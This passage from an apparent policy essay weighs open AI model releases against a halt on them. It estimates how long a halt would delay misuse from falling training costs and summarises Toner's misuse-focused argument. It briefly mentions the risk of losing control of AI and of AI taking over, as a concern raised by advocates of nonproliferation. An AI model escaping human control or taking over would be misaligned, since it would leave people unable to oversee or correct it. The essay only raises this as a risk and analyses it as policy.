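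A halt could lengthen the buffer a good deal. With open releases, it is roughly the lag, so between four and ten months depending on the test. Without them, an attacker has to wait until training is cheap enough. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that took 10^26 operations to train, and the attacker can afford 10^24, or about $1.7 million of chip time. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, the wait in years is:

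log(100) / log(*g*)

This gives a buffer of about four years if efficiency triples each year, two years if it improves tenfold annually, and just over one year if it improves 60-fold. Even the shortest of these is longer than the buffer that open releases leave. The calculation assumes that no leak or theft happens first and that the attacker can manage a large training run.

Toner concedes that this might not be enough if AI advances very fast. She thinks the world would have poor chances if, within a few years, it faced several new threats at once along with economic disruption and the risk of losing control of AI. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how that could happen. If AI systems can improve AI software without more hardware, extremely dangerous capabilities might appear before anyone is ready, and safeguards that had been adequate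 could quickly become inadequate. The software improvements would also make training cheaper, so the buffer would shrink just when people most needed time for defensive work such as rebuilding hospitals' computer systems, which no government can do in a month.

Near superintelligence, a few months might decide the outcome. That is a serious objection to relying on adaptation, but not obviously to withholding weights, since a year's delay would cover a dangerous period that lasts only months. Toner has found that many people who argue for nonproliferation, when pressed, expect progress to be so fast that controls would be needed only briefly, and worry at least as much about AI taking over as about terrorists. She limits her own argument to misuse and is much less confident that people could adapt to machines more capable than themselves.

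Very fast progress would also reduce a halt's effect on the number of actors near the frontier. Suppose the frontier rose by 150 points a year, ten times the recent pace. An open model released six months behind the frontier would then be 75 points behind, and the last open model released before a halt a year earlier would be even further behind. Neither could compete with the leading systems, and a lead of a few months matters most under these conditions. A halt would still determine how many people had the older and perhaps dangerous model.
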